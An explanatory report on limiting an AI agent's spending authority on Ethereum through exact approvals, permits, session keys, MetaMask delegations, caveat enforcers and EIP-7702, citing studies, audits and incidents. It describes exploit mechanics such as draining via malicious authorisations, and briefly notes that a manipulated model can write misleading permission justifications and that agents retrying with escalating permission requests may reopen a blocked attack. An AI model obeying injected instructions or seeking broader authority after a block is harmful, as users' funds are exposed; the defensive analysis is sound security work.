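Wang and colleagues were the first to systematically measure unlimited approvals. They searched every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and found 25.4 million approvals, of which 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. They counted an approval as unlimited only if it was for the largest possible number or the token's entire supply. Another 23% were for amounts above 2²⁴⁸, which is unlimited in practice, so the 60% figure is conservative. Only 1.8% of approvals set an allowance back to zero.

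The applications were largely responsible for unlimited approvals. All 22 that the researchers tried asked for an unlimited allowance, and only two let users change the amount. Curve and Yearn displayed the amount the user wanted to spend but prepared an unlimited approval. Three of nine wallets let the user edit the approved amount before signing.

Wang and colleagues sorted users of three dollar-pegged tokens by risk. Users with no outstanding allowance had no risk, those with an allowance but no balance had low risk, and those with both an allowance and a balance, about 22% of users, had high risk. These labels describe exposure, not the likelihood of theft, and a user with one exposed dollar gets the same label as a user with a million. The low-risk label also understates the risk to an empty account that an agent will refill next week.

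For ten common pairs of spender and token, the researchers found that users left nothing exposed in 2,475 of about 1.5 million cases (0.2%), either by approving exactly what they spent or by resetting the allowance to zero afterwards.

All of this describes Ethereum in 2021, but unlimited approvals have continued. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, counted 1,146,213 of them on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, about 3,100 a day. It doesn't give the total number of approvals, so it can't show whether the 60% share has fallen. It also found 20 wallet extensions that warned about one type of unlimited approval but not about an equivalent call to `approve` with a huge amount.

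Ruaro and colleagues studied the spenders instead. They built a tool that searches a contract for paths that let an outsider make it call transferFrom, then tries to build a working attack in a local simulation. They ran it on 424,676 contracts that had received approvals. The tool flagged 32,582 as potentially vulnerable and produced working attacks against 410. The 32,582 figure overstates the danger, because access controls stopped the attack in 14,053 of those contracts. They also count at least 22 public incidents of this type since 2020, with $65 million stolen.

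Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* lists a broader range of incidents, including stolen admin keys and hijacked websites, and puts the total since 2020 at over $356 million. Revoke.cash sells a service for cancelling approvals, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but each entry names a specific incident. Revoke.cash described 2025 as a relatively good year, with just over $6 million stolen, compared with $80 million in 2024. The entries for 2026 up to late September add up to about $25 million. One of them is Aperture Finance, an AI-powered service that manages users' positions on exchanges. Its users lost about $3.7 million through approvals they had granted so that it could act for them.

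### Five approvals over a year

Suppose an account holds $100,000 in one token and has unlimited approvals to five protocols. If each protocol has an independent 2% chance per year of a compromise that lets an attacker use its approvals, the chance that at least one is compromised within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If any compromise takes the full balance, the expected loss over that year is about $9,600.

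With an allowance of $5,000 per protocol, the chance of a compromise is the same, but the expected loss is 2% of $5,000, or $100, per protocol and $500 in total.

| Approvals to five protocols | Chance of at least one compromise | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, open for a year | 9.6% | $9,600 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 each, open for a year | 9.6% | $500 | $25,000 |
| Unlimited, open for a week | 0.19% | $190 | $100,000 |
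| Unlimited, forgotten for five years | 39.7% | $39,700 | $100,000 |

By this calculation, an unlimited approval that lasts a week has a lower expected loss than a $5,000 approval that lasts a year, but its worst case is four times as high. The SwapNet theft is also a reason to distrust the 0.19%, because the calculation assumes that compromises happen at random times. An attacker who already knows of a flaw may strike as soon as a large balance appears, which would make someone with $100,000 exposed a more likely victim than someone with $5,000.

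The 2% is also invented, and the risk varies widely among real protocols. Their failures aren't independent if they share code or an administrator. If all five always failed together, the expected loss from unlimited approvals would fall to $2,000. The expected loss from capped approvals would still be $500, but it would come from a 2% chance of losing $25,000. The example leaves out deposits held inside the protocols, which an allowance doesn't limit, and the chance that the user learns of an attack in time to revoke the approvals. It also assumes that the agent doesn't renew a used allowance. If the agent automatically approved another $5,000 each time the allowance ran out, a compromised protocol could drain the entire account in 20 rounds.

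### Permits and Permit2

An owner can also create an allowance without sending a transaction. *ERC-2612* adds a function called `permit`, which sets the allowance using a message the owner has signed. The message specifies the spender, the amount, a serial number and a deadline. Anyone can then submit it to the token contract and pay the fee. The contract checks the signature and records the same allowance that `approve` would have.

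A permit's deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit, and the resulting allowance does not expire. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on local copies of the contracts. In one case, a buyer had authorised a payment of 285.09 USDC within about 46 hours. The permit named the right payee and amount, and its deadline was about 31 hours away. The researchers submitted it at once, waited until 30 days after the buyer's authorisation had ended, and then moved the full 285.09 USDC to an attacker's address.

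Many tokens have no permit function, so Uniswap built Permit2, a shared contract that adds signed approvals to any ERC-20 token. The owner first gives Permit2 an ordinary approval for the token, usually an unlimited one. Permit2 then moves tokens only when the owner has signed a further message. That message authorizes either a signature transfer, which works once before a deadline, or an allowance, which works repeatedly up to a set amount until it expires. If the message sets the expiration to zero, the allowance lasts only for the block in which someone submits it. In both forms, the spender normally still chooses the recipient.

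Signed approvals can bypass rules that inspect only transactions. When an agent signs a permit, the user's account sends no transaction, so a filter on outgoing transactions doesn't catch it. Someone else's account later sends the transaction that creates the allowance. If the user's account is a smart account, a token that accepts its permits has to call the account's code to validate the signature, so the account's limits must cover that validation as well as its transactions.

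Simulating the result does not reliably help either, because a new allowance changes no balance. In tests by You and colleagues, an ordinary simulation accepted 840 of 1,680 signed objects that could break the buyer's terms, and still accepted 630 when it also checked for leftover allowances. The researchers' own checker, which works out every transfer a signature could lead to, rejected all 1,680. They wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, but a separate program that composed its own attacks found no violation in anything the checker had accepted.

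Their strictest rule prohibits all permits, because a permit lets the spender choose who receives the tokens. This works for payments because a USDC owner, for instance, can instead sign a transfer under the ERC-3009 standard, which fixes the recipient, amount and time window and creates no allowance. But a standard vault deposit needs an allowance, so a DeFi agent has to trust the spender to some extent and limit how much the spender can take and for how long.

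### Exact amounts, batches and short-lived permits

The simplest remedy is to approve only what the next action will spend. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the code of deployed contracts. An exact approval stopped the spender from taking more than the agreed total, but it didn't restrict who received the tokens or prevent late use.

Agents also can't always know exactly how much a trade will use. If an agent approves 10,050 USDC to allow for a price change and the trade uses 9,990, an approval for 60 USDC remains. Lowering an existing allowance is also risky. If the owner cuts it from 5,000 to 1,000, a hostile spender who notices the pending transaction can take 5,000 before the change takes effect and another 1,000 afterwards.

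A smart account can avoid most of this by approving, using and resetting the allowance in one batch. In the USDC example, the batch would approve the vault for 10,000, deposit 10,000, and reset the approval to zero. If the deposit fails, the approval reverts too, and if the deposit uses less than expected, the last call clears the remaining allowance. This leaves no allowance for an attacker to use later, but a vault that is already malicious can still take the 10,000 during the deposit.

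An externally owned account can send the same three calls separately, but the allowance stays open if the agent crashes before the reset. By the formula above, a separate reset uses about 24,000 gas, roughly half as much as the approval. A batch uses less gas because it incurs the 21,000 fixed charge only once, though smart accounts add some overhead.

An exact permit has a similar effect if the agent submits it in the same transaction as the deposit. It avoids a separate approval, but both the token and the protocol have to support it. Software that assumes support can be exploited. In January 2022 attackers exploited the bridge Multichain by making it call permit on tokens that lacked the function. On some of those tokens the call did nothing but raised no error, so the bridge went on to spend old allowances that users had left open.

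| Method | What can remain open | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact approval in its own transaction | The full amount if the action fails, or any unspent remainder | About 46,000 gas each time |
| Approve, use and reset in one batch | Nothing | Two extra calls, and a smart account |
| Exact ERC-2612 permit, submitted with the action | The signature until its deadline if nobody submits it, or any unspent remainder | One signature and a small amount of gas, on tokens that support it |
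| Permit2 allowance with a short expiration | The underlying approval to Permit2, usually unlimited | One approval per token, then a signature and some gas each time |

For an agent with a smart account, the batch is the best default because it works with any ordinary ERC-20 token and nobody has to remember to revoke the approval afterward. Permit2 is more useful when a protocol has to take tokens several times over a few hours. Its expiration date ends the protocol's allowance, whereas an ERC-2612 deadline only limits when the permit can be submitted. But the token approval to Permit2 itself remains in place, so one deceptive signature can expose the account's whole balance of that token. A user who retires such an agent still has to revoke that approval, since disabling the agent's key only prevents new signatures.

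## Delegations whose limits a contract enforces

A token approval limits what a protocol can take from the user's account, but not what the agent can make the account do. A smart account can limit the agent in two ways. Its own code can accept a session key and check every operation the key signs. Alternatively, the user can sign a delegation, which the agent presents to a separate contract. That contract checks the delegation's conditions and then makes the account act.

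### Session keys under ERC-4337

Suppose the agent uses a session key to deposit the user's 10,000 USDC in the vault. Under Ethereum's ERC-4337 specification, it prepares a UserOperation, a message with the account's address, the calldata for the deposit, a serial number and the fees the account will pay. The agent signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of this message that also covers the chain and the EntryPoint contract, so nobody can reuse the signature on another chain.

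A bundler tests the operation and drops it if it fails validation. Otherwise the bundler sends it to EntryPoint, which calls the account's validateUserOp function. The account confirms that the call came from EntryPoint, identifies the key behind the signature and looks up that key's rules. It can then check in the calldata that the contract is the vault, the function is deposit and the receiver is the user. If the operation passes, validateUserOp returns the period during which the operation is valid. If the signature is wrong, the function returns an error value and EntryPoint doesn't execute the operation. After validation, EntryPoint calls the account again with the calldata, and the account makes the deposit.

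ERC-4337 requires the account to check the signature on each user operation, but the account's developer decides which keys the account accepts and what each key may do. If the code checks only that a session key is on its list of accepted keys and never reads the calldata, that key can do anything the owner's key can.

A session key can exceed its spending limit if the account reads the spending counter during validation but updates it only during execution, because EntryPoint validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them. If the key has 100 USDC left to spend and an attacker puts two transfers of 100 USDC in one bundle, both pass validation and 200 USDC leaves the account. To prevent this, the code has to update the counter during validation or check it again during execution.

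A session key also exposes the account's ether through fees. The signer chooses the fee, and whoever submits the bundle names the address that collects it. Unless the account's code limits fees, an attacker whose session key permits only harmless calls could add 10 million units of extra gas at 100 gwei, submit the bundle themselves and collect about 1 ETH.

*Agent wallets* (2026), by the infrastructure company Alchemy about its own product, lists the permissions a user can set for a session key. The user can cap the total transfers and approvals of one token, cap the gas, permit every function of one contract or only certain functions, and set an expiry. For example, one grant could let a key use a single staking contract for 24 hours, with a cap of 100 USDC. None of the listed types restricts a function's inputs, so a key that may call Aave's withdraw function could still send the money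 to an attacker.

### How an agent redeems a delegation

ERC-7710 defines a common interface for delegates to use the permissions an account has granted them. A contract called the Delegation Manager checks the grant and then calls the account that issued it. Wallet developers had begun to create their own session key formats, which could tie an application to one wallet. Dan Finlay of MetaMask, who co-wrote the standard, cites this in its discussion thread as a reason for a common interface.

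MetaMask's Delegation Framework is a set of contracts that implements ERC-7710 and adds caveats. Each caveat consists of the address of an enforcer, which is a contract that checks one kind of restriction, and the terms to check, such as a token and a maximum amount. MetaMask describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The user's account signs a delegation that names the agent as delegate and lists the caveats. The agent stores the signed delegation, and nothing goes on the blockchain yet.
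2. The agent calls the manager's redeemDelegations function with the delegation, the call it wants the account to make and an execution mode.
3. The manager checks that the caller is the named delegate, that the signature is valid and that the user hasn't disabled the delegation.
4. The manager runs each enforcer's "before" hook, a function that inspects the proposed call. An enforcer with a spending limit updates its counter at this point.
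5. The manager tells the user's account to make the call. The vault or token contract sees the user's account as the caller, not the agent.
6. The manager runs each enforcer's "after" hook, which can check the result, such as a change in the user's balance.

According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, the whole redemption reverts if any hook's condition fails. Suppose a delegation permits one swap and requires the user to receive at least 0.1 of a token that represents ether. The "before" hook for the call limit raises its count from 0 to 1, but the exchange delivers only 0.09. The "after" hook for the balance then reverts the transaction. The user gets the original tokens back, the count returns to 0, and the delegate loses only the transaction fee.

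A redemption can continue after a failed call if it uses one of the "try" modes listed in MetaMask's *Delegation Manager*. If a counter is updated before the call, the failed call may still count against the delegation's limit, even though nothing was transferred. Some enforcers avoid this by rejecting those modes.

ERC-7710 also lets an agent redeem several delegations in one transaction, and Ethereum's newer text of the standard requires all of them to succeed or fail together. This could protect the USDC move just as batching protects the approve, deposit and reset calls. But MetaMask's documentation is inconsistent about support for it. According to the Delegation Manager page, no enforcer works in the framework's batch modes, but MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists three caveats for batches. A developer would have to test the exact combination before relying on it.

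The manager needs broad power. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask DeleGator* (2024), an early audit of the framework, describes the manager as having full authority to act for the account. A flaw in the manager could therefore expose assets that no delegation covers.

### What each caveat restricts

A delegation without caveats carries the account's full authority, so the user with 30,000 USDC of assets could lose all of it, just as if the agent held the private key. This default is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It also weakens accounts that need two signatures because, as Consensys Diligence points out, the delegate can act alone once both signers have approved the delegation.

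| Caveat | What the user sets | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed targets | Contract addresses | Every function of those contracts |
| Allowed methods | Function selectors | The inputs to those functions |
| Allowed calldata | The bytes expected at one position | Everything else in the call |
| Fixed token limit | One token and a total | The recipient and the timing |
| Periodic token limit | A token, an amount, the period's length and a start date | The recipient and any end date |
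| Streaming token limit | A starting amount, a rate, a maximum total and a start time | A large withdrawal after a quiet spell |
| Call count | The number of redemptions | The size of each one |
| Time limit | The earliest and latest time | Anything the other caveats permit in between |
| Balance change | An account, a token, and a minimum increase or maximum decrease | The cause of the change, and other tokens |

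A call has to satisfy every caveat in the delegation, but it needs to match only one entry in a caveat's list. This can permit combinations the user didn't intend. If the allowed targets are the USDC contract and the vault, and the allowed methods are approve and deposit, the agent can also call approve on the vault. The vault's shares are a token, so an attacker could use that call to approve their own address to take them. Using one delegation for approve on USDC and another for deposit on the vault avoids this.

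The calldata caveat can fix the recipient of a withdrawal. In a call to Aave's withdraw function, the four-byte selector is followed by three 32-byte inputs: token, amount and recipient. The recipient starts at byte 68, counting from zero. The user sets the expected value there to their own address, padded to 32 bytes, and a withdrawal to any other address reverts. Without this check, an agent with a narrow list of functions could still give away all 10,000 USDC.

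The same method is unsafe for variable-length inputs, such as text or the list of tokens in a trading route. In the calldata, the position for such an input holds a pointer to where its data begins. An attacker can leave the expected bytes where the enforcer checks and change the pointer so that the contract reads different data. Consensys Diligence warned that this could bypass the restriction completely, and MetaMask now recommends the caveat only for fixed-length inputs. If the whole call is known in advance, the user can use a caveat that fixes the target, the ether sent and all the calldata, so the agent decides only when to make the call.

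A newer, narrower caveat in MetaMask's reference restricts the delegate to revoking token approvals. An agent with that permission could revoke approvals the user has forgotten, and an attacker who controlled the agent could do little more than interrupt services that rely on approvals.

### Fixed, periodic and streaming limits

A limit of $500 a day allows $45,000 over 90 days. If the 90 days begin partway through one of the limit's daily periods, they overlap 91 periods and the total rises to $45,500.

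MetaMask's enforcer resets the $500 daily limit at the start of each fixed period, so an attacker can take $1,000 in two minutes, half just before a reset and half just after it. With a limit of A per period of length P, up to A × (⌈T/P⌉ + 1) can leave during any stretch of length T, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At $500 a day, that is $4,000 over seven days. An hourly limit of $20.83 would keep the daily total near $500 and reduce the amount available around a reset to about $42, but the agent could no longer make a single payment of $100.

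Unused amounts from a periodic limit don't carry over, whereas a streaming limit lets them build up. At any moment, the amount available under a streaming limit is

min(maximum, starting amount + rate × time elapsed) − amount already spent.

A stream of $500 a day has no reset to exploit, and only about 69 cents becomes available every two minutes. But if the agent spends nothing for 60 days, whoever then takes control of it can withdraw $30,000. A lower maximum would limit this buildup, but the maximum is a lifetime total, so a stream with a maximum of $1,000 stops permanently once it has released $1,000.

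Suppose an attacker gains control minutes before the end of day 60 of a 90-day grant, and the agent has spent nothing so far.

| Limit on the grant | Taken within minutes | Taken by day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 a day, periodic | $1,000 | $15,500 |
| $500 a day, streaming, with a $45,000 maximum | About $30,000 | $45,000 |
| $500 a day, periodic, and a fixed total of $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

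The combination in the last row works well for many payment agents because the daily limit gives the user time to notice a theft, and the fixed total caps the loss if they don't.

A periodic limit needs a separate time limit. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (2025) found that the enforcer for periodic limits on several tokens has no end date. MetaMask replied that this is intentional, because users can add a time caveat. Without one, a limit of $500 a day allows up to $182,500 of spending in a year. MetaMask's example adds a seven-day time limit to a grant of 10 USDC.

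The enforcers count a token's smallest units, not dollars. USDC has six decimal places, so 500 USDC is 500,000,000 units. A developer who assumed 18 decimal places, which many other tokens have, would set the limit at 500 trillion USDC, which in practice is no limit.

### Passing authority to a second agent

A user might let a coordinating agent spend up to 1,000 USDC, and that agent might let a trading agent spend up to 200 of it. The coordinating agent does this by signing a second delegation that contains the hash of the first. To spend, the trading agent presents both delegations to the manager, which checks that the user signed the first, that the coordinating agent signed the second, and that the call satisfies the caveats of both, so neither agent can remove a restriction the user set.

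Each limit has its own counter. If the trading agent spends 150 USDC, the counters for its 200 USDC limit and the user's 1,000 USDC limit both rise by 150. If the coordinating agent then spends 840 directly, the user's counter reaches 990. The trading agent's grant caps its spending but doesn't reserve money for it. The agent still has 50 left under that grant, but a payment of 50 would revert because it would bring the user's total to 1,040.

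The coordinating agent could grant six agents 200 USDC each, or 1,200 in total. The agents can still spend only 1,000 between them, because a shared counter tracks every payment against the user's 1,000 USDC limit. If the user instead signs a separate 200 USDC grant for each agent, there is no shared counter and they can spend all 1,200.

MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that an enforcer records spending under the hash of the delegation, so two delegations with identical terms share a counter. Changing the salt, an arbitrary number in the delegation, produces a different hash and a fresh allowance. A wallet that renews a 1,000 USDC grant with a new salt and leaves the old grant active therefore authorises up to 2,000 USDC.

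The same problem can arise within the chain. Suppose the coordinating agent wants two trading agents to share 200 USDC but grants each of them 200. Together they can spend 400, which is still within the user's 1,000. To enforce a joint limit, the coordinating agent can delegate 200 to an intermediate account, which then delegates to both traders. That account's counter tracks all their spending. Calculating the worst-case loss requires finding where the chains meet, because a limit below that point applies to only one branch.

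The user can't always prevent an agent from passing its authority to others. MetaMask has a caveat that restricts which addresses may redeem a delegation, but a delegate with a smart account can bypass it. If Alice names Bob as the only redeemer, Bob can create another delegation that lets Carol act through his account. The restriction is more useful when the delegate is an externally owned account with no delegation functions, though its owner could still share the key.

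### A spending budget or calls from the user's account

A delegation can let the agent withdraw money to its own account and use it there, or call DeFi protocols from the user's account. The choice affects what an attacker can take and who owns the assets afterwards.

MetaMask's periodic token limits are designed for withdrawals. The code Consensys Diligence audited in 2025 accepts only a token's transfer function, and checks the amount but not the recipient. An agent can use such a grant to withdraw 500 USDC a day, for example, but not to make the user's account deposit in a vault. Once the money reaches the agent's account, the user's caveats no longer apply to it. The agent can then use any protocol without the user having to predict which functions it will need. But the agent's account owns whatever it buys, and the user depends on the agent to send the money back.

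The daily limit also doesn't cap how much the agent holds. An agent that draws 500 USDC every day and returns nothing has 30,000 after 60 days. An attacker who then steals its key gets all 30,000, plus whatever they can still draw. The user could reduce the possible loss by replacing the daily limit with a fixed budget and renewing it only after the agent returns the previous one.

With direct calls, deposits and vault shares stay in the user's name. With a budget, the agent would have to hold all of the existing 10,000 USDC to move it from Aave to the vault. If direct calls fix every recipient, an attacker could do little more than cause fees and poorly timed transactions. However, one missing restriction can expose far more than a budget would, and each new protocol adds functions and inputs to restrict.

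A budget therefore suits small trades across protocols the user can't name in advance. Direct calls suit large deposits that follow a predictable path.

### Open delegations

Anyone can redeem an open delegation, so its caveats are the only protection. The first use publishes the signed delegation on the blockchain, because redeemDelegations takes it as an input. If someone spends 30 USDC of an open 100 USDC grant, anyone who reads that transaction can copy the delegation and try to take the remaining 70. An attacker who sees the transaction while it is pending could act before it is confirmed.

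An agent with a known address rarely needs an open delegation. A delegation that names the agent is much safer to store in logs or in the agent's memory, because a thief would also need the agent's key to redeem it.

Open delegations also caused a problem with a caveat that charges the delegate for using a grant. The delegate pays by including a second delegation that authorises the payment. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework* (2024) found that an attacker watching pending transactions could copy this payment delegation and use it first, so the honest delegate would pay for the attacker's use of the grant. MetaMask fixed this by tying the payment to the redeemer's address.

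### Errors that auditors found in the enforcers

The enforcers are contracts too, and a mistake in one can cancel a restriction that the user set correctly. In the June 2024 version of the framework, auditors found that two balance checks could both count the same payment. Suppose two delegations in a chain each require the same account to receive 100 USDC. Each check would record the balance before the action and test for an increase of 100 afterwards, so a single payment of 100 would satisfy both, although the account should receive 200.

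The auditors also described a way to fake a payment without any coding error. If a user has 100 USDC in unclaimed rewards that anyone can send to their address, an attacker can trigger that transfer between the two balance readings. The balance rises by 100 USDC, but the money already belonged to the user. The auditors suggested receiving payments at a fresh address, which is awkward for a DeFi agent because it normally needs to return assets to an account the user already uses.

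Consensys Diligence's October 2024 review, *MetaMask Delegation Framework*, warns of a related danger in enforcers for other types of token. During the delegated call, another contract can start a second sequence of calls before the first has finished and change the balance unexpectedly. The review advises users to be very cautious about relying on a balance change alone.

The 2025 audit found no critical design issues but found a major one in how the account transfers tokens. Some tokens return "false" when a transfer fails instead of reverting. The account didn't check for this, so the enforcer could reduce the agent's allowance even though no tokens had moved. An agent might then record a payment that never happened. MetaMask added a warning to its documentation instead of changing the code.

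Consensys, the company that develops MetaMask, also owns the auditing firm, so the audits are less independent than an outside review. The June 2024 auditors hadn't checked the fixes, and MetaMask has changed the code several times since. Still, the auditors acknowledged the design's limits, counting incorrect use of enforcers and too few restrictions in general among the main security risks. A user's rule, such as "only trade with this money", must be translated into an enforcer's check of the bytes at a numbered position, and an error in that translation can leave a gap even when every contract works correctly.

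### The draft status of ERC-7710

Ethereum's standards site listed ERC-7710 as a draft in April 2026, with the note "Needs discussion" in its security section. The proposal has already changed in ways that affect compatibility. An earlier version required each account to have a particular function for delegated actions and allowed only one call at a time. McPeck and colleagues dropped both restrictions so that more existing accounts could use the standard and an agent could group calls.

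ERC-7710 standardises how to call a Delegation Manager, but not the caveats. Each manager defines what a delegation contains and how to check it, so a $500 daily limit that works with MetaMask's manager may not work with another company's. An agent that supports ERC-7710 can send requests to both managers in the same form, but the user still has to examine each manager's rules separately.

Ethereum's newer text lists AI agents as a use for the standard and advises applications to simulate each redemption first, since a delegation may have expired or the user may have revoked it. A redemption can still fail after a successful simulation, because the blockchain's state can change before the transaction executes. The text also suggests that applications consider retrying with "escalating permission requests" after a failure. This is risky for an AI agent, because a failed redemption may mean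 that a caveat has just stopped an attack. If the agent then automatically requests broader authority and the user approves, the attacker gets a second chance.

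## How an agent requests permission and what the user signs

An agent has to obtain a delegation before it can redeem one. ERC-7715, a companion to ERC-7710, defines how an application asks a wallet for permission to act from a user's account. The standard gives two reasons for such requests: approving every transaction by hand is tedious, and a user who is offline can't approve anything, which rules out limit orders and automated trading.

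A user with an ordinary externally owned account must first sign an EIP-7702 authorisation, which attaches contract code to the account. Every permission the agent receives afterwards depends on that code.

### The steps of an ERC-7715 request

Suppose an agent will buy ether with 10 USDC a day for 30 days. Its software first queries the wallet for the permission types it supports, along with the chains and rules supported for each. In the standard's sample response, the wallet supports a token allowance but no rules for it, so an agent couldn't set an expiry date on that allowance.

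The software then sends the request, which has five main fields.

| Field | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| chainId | Ethereum's main network | Limits the permission to one blockchain |
| from | The user's account, or blank | Names the account that grants the permission |
| to | The agent's account | Names the account that may use the permission |
| permission | 10 USDC every 86,400 seconds | Sets the type and amount, and whether the wallet may change them |
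| rules | Expiry after 30 days | Adds conditions, if the request includes any |

If "from" is blank, the user chooses the account. Someone with assets worth 30,000 USDC in one account and 500 USDC in another could choose the smaller account and risk at most 500 USDC.

The "to" field names the agent, which may be able to send the money anywhere. The field is easy to misread because in a payment it would name the payee. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, it names a session account that holds no tokens and exists only to request and redeem permissions.

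The wallet displays the request, and the user approves or rejects it. If the user approves, the wallet returns the terms it granted, the address of the Delegation Manager, and a string called the context. The agent gives the context to the Delegation Manager when it redeems the permission.

None of the five fields proves who is making the request. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-7715*, one participant asked how a wallet identifies an application and later confirms that it is the same one. The standard warns that a malicious application could pose as a legitimate one, and requires wallets to display permissions clearly and alert users to dangerous ones.

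### Changes to the request

Each permission includes a true-or-false setting called isAdjustmentAllowed. If it is true, the wallet may "reduce or increase" the authority to suit the user. A user could lower the limit in the example to 5 USDC a day, but a 10 USDC trade would then revert. Raising the limit to 20 would give the agent twice the authority it needs.

If the setting is false, the user can only accept or refuse the request as written. The standard's example is a payment that needs a specific amount. The application chooses the setting, so an agent could ask for 1,000 USDC a day and prevent the user from lowering the limit to 10. A spending budget rarely needs this restriction, since an agent with a smaller budget can buy less.

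The standard also says that the values in the response may not match those requested, so anyone calculating the worst-case loss should use the response. In the standard's example, the application requests a fixed allowance with an expiry date and forbids adjustment, but the sample response has an allowance 65,536 times as large and no expiry. The example may just be careless, and even the larger amount is worth only about ten cents with ether at $3,000.

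The expiry date is also worth checking because a request may not include one. An earlier version of the request, quoted in the discussion thread, required an expiry, but the current standard makes all rules optional. MetaMask's *What's new in v1.0.0?* lists the same change in its developer kit. The example grant allows 300 USDC of spending in total with a 30-day expiry, but has no total limit without one.

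### Budgets without a destination

An agent can't currently ask MetaMask for permission to "deposit only into this vault". MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*, for version 1.7.0 of the kit, lists seven permission types. Six set a fixed, periodic or streaming budget for ether or another token. The seventh lets the agent revoke token approvals. None has a field for a recipient, a protocol or a function.

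According to MetaMask's *Supported Advanced Permissions*, the ordinary MetaMask wallet supports periodic and streaming budgets from version 13.23.0. TokenPocket, another wallet that supports ERC-7715, also offers both. The sample response in MetaMask's *Get supported permissions* includes only one rule, an expiry date.

The agent that buys ether could therefore send 10 USDC a day to an attacker instead, because its permission only caps how much USDC it can transfer. The user might accept this risk for a small daily budget, but it is much harder to accept for the 10,000 USDC move from Aave to the vault. If the user withdrew the money from Aave by hand and granted a 10,000 USDC budget, an attacker who controlled the agent could take all of it in one transaction. A ten-minute expiry would help only if the attack came after the ten minutes were up.

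MetaMask's requests also have an optional "justification", in which the application explains why it wants the permission, but this text doesn't restrict the permission. One of MetaMask's examples is a stream of 0.1 USDC per second with a maximum of 2 USDC, and its justification is "Permission to use 0.1 USDC per second". The maximum is optional and defaults to no limit, in which case the same justification would describe a grant of 8,640 USDC a day.

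The justification for a permission request is even less trustworthy when an AI model writes it, because an attacker who has manipulated the model can choose the words the user reads. A wallet should therefore build its main description from the fields that the contract will enforce, and label the justification as written by the agent.

### Why MetaMask separates permissions from raw delegations

A raw delegation could express the vault rule, since MetaMask's calldata caveat can fix the receiver of a deposit. But MetaMask's browser extension doesn't let users sign raw delegations that an application has written.

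MetaMask uses a fixed set of permission types because people can't read raw delegations. Without fixed types, the application would have to explain the delegation to the user, and a malicious application could describe a small budget while requesting a delegation with no caveats, which would expose the whole account. With them, the wallet can interpret each field and display the token, amount, period and start date without relying on the application's description.

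The drawback is that the narrowest grant for a DeFi task may be one the user can't approve through the extension. Many vaults follow ERC-4626, so a wallet could avoid this problem for them by adding a permission type for vault deposits, with fields for the vault and the maximum amount. The wallet would always set the receiver of the shares to the user. The user would see "deposit up to 10,000 USDC in this vault, for your own account", and the wallet would write the caveats.

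ERC-7715 allows new permission types, but each should have its own published standard. Otherwise, two developers could use the same name for different permissions, and a wallet might grant something the application didn't request. Until more types exist, developers who need a destination limit have to use raw delegations outside the extension, and the user has to rely more on the application's explanation.

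### How EIP-7702 attaches code to an account

Before granting any of these permissions, a MetaMask user has to upgrade their account to a MetaMask smart account. For an externally owned account, EIP-7702 makes this possible without changing the address:

1. The account's private key signs an authorisation with a chain number, the address of a contract, and the account's next serial number.
2. Someone includes the signed authorisation in a transaction and pays the fee. This can be the user or anyone else who has the signature.
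3. The network checks the signature, the chain and the serial number, then writes a pointer to the contract into the account.
4. Every later call to the account runs that contract's code with the account's full authority.

The pointer stays until another authorisation replaces or removes it. It remains even if the rest of the transaction fails. The authorisation has no field for an amount, a permitted action or an expiry date.

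*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lists weaker keys with specific permissions as one of its three main goals. But according to the proposal, the attached code has unrestricted access to the account, and a permission system can't limit it at this level. The limits have to be part of the code or of modules built on it.

The user therefore has to choose trustworthy code before any narrower permission can protect them. Suppose the user with 30,000 USDC of assets attaches a malicious contract and then approves a budget of 10 USDC a day. The contract can transfer all 30,000 without calling a Delegation Manager, so the budget doesn't limit the loss.

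Code that isn't malicious can also be unsafe if its developer didn't design it for existing accounts. Many wallet contracts record their owner at deployment, but this step doesn't run when an existing account attaches the code. In *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, Huang, Liu and colleagues found accounts that had attached such contracts and so had no owner on record. In their example, any outsider could then register as the owner.

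They also found 500 attached addresses that had no code. Some of these may be harmless, but an attacker can calculate a contract's future address, persuade a user to authorise it while there is no code to inspect, and then deploy malicious code there.

Buterin and colleagues say that wallets must not let applications suggest authorisations, because few users can verify the code that an authorisation attaches to their account. A participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-7702* adds that judging this code is harder than spotting a harmful batch of calls, because it requires analysing everything the code could do. The wallet's developer should choose and audit the code, and an agent should have no way to propose it.

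Applications and wallets don't always follow this advice. Huang and colleagues report that applications and attackers prepare authorisations for users to sign, and that common wallet screens may show only a summary, such as "upgrade account", without the contract's address.

### The phishing study

In *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (December 2025), Qi, Wang and colleagues tested what happens after a user signs a malicious authorisation. They adapted a local Ethereum simulator to process EIP-7702 transactions and attached a contract that sends away everything in the victim's account whenever anyone calls it. The account started with about 10,000 test ETH and 2,000 test tokens.

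When the victim sent 0.1 ETH to their own address, the code took all the tokens and nearly all the ether. The attacker then called the account with an empty message and collected what remained. When another contract later sent the account 0.1 ETH, the code immediately forwarded it to the attacker. The victim's single authorisation let the code steal money that arrived later as well as what the account already held.

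An authorisation with chain ID 0 is valid on every chain that supports EIP-7702. This lets a user upgrade the same address on several networks with one signature, but a thief who obtains that signature can also use it on all of them. Qi and colleagues submitted one such authorisation to three simulated chains. All three accepted it, and the victim lost the ether and tokens on each.

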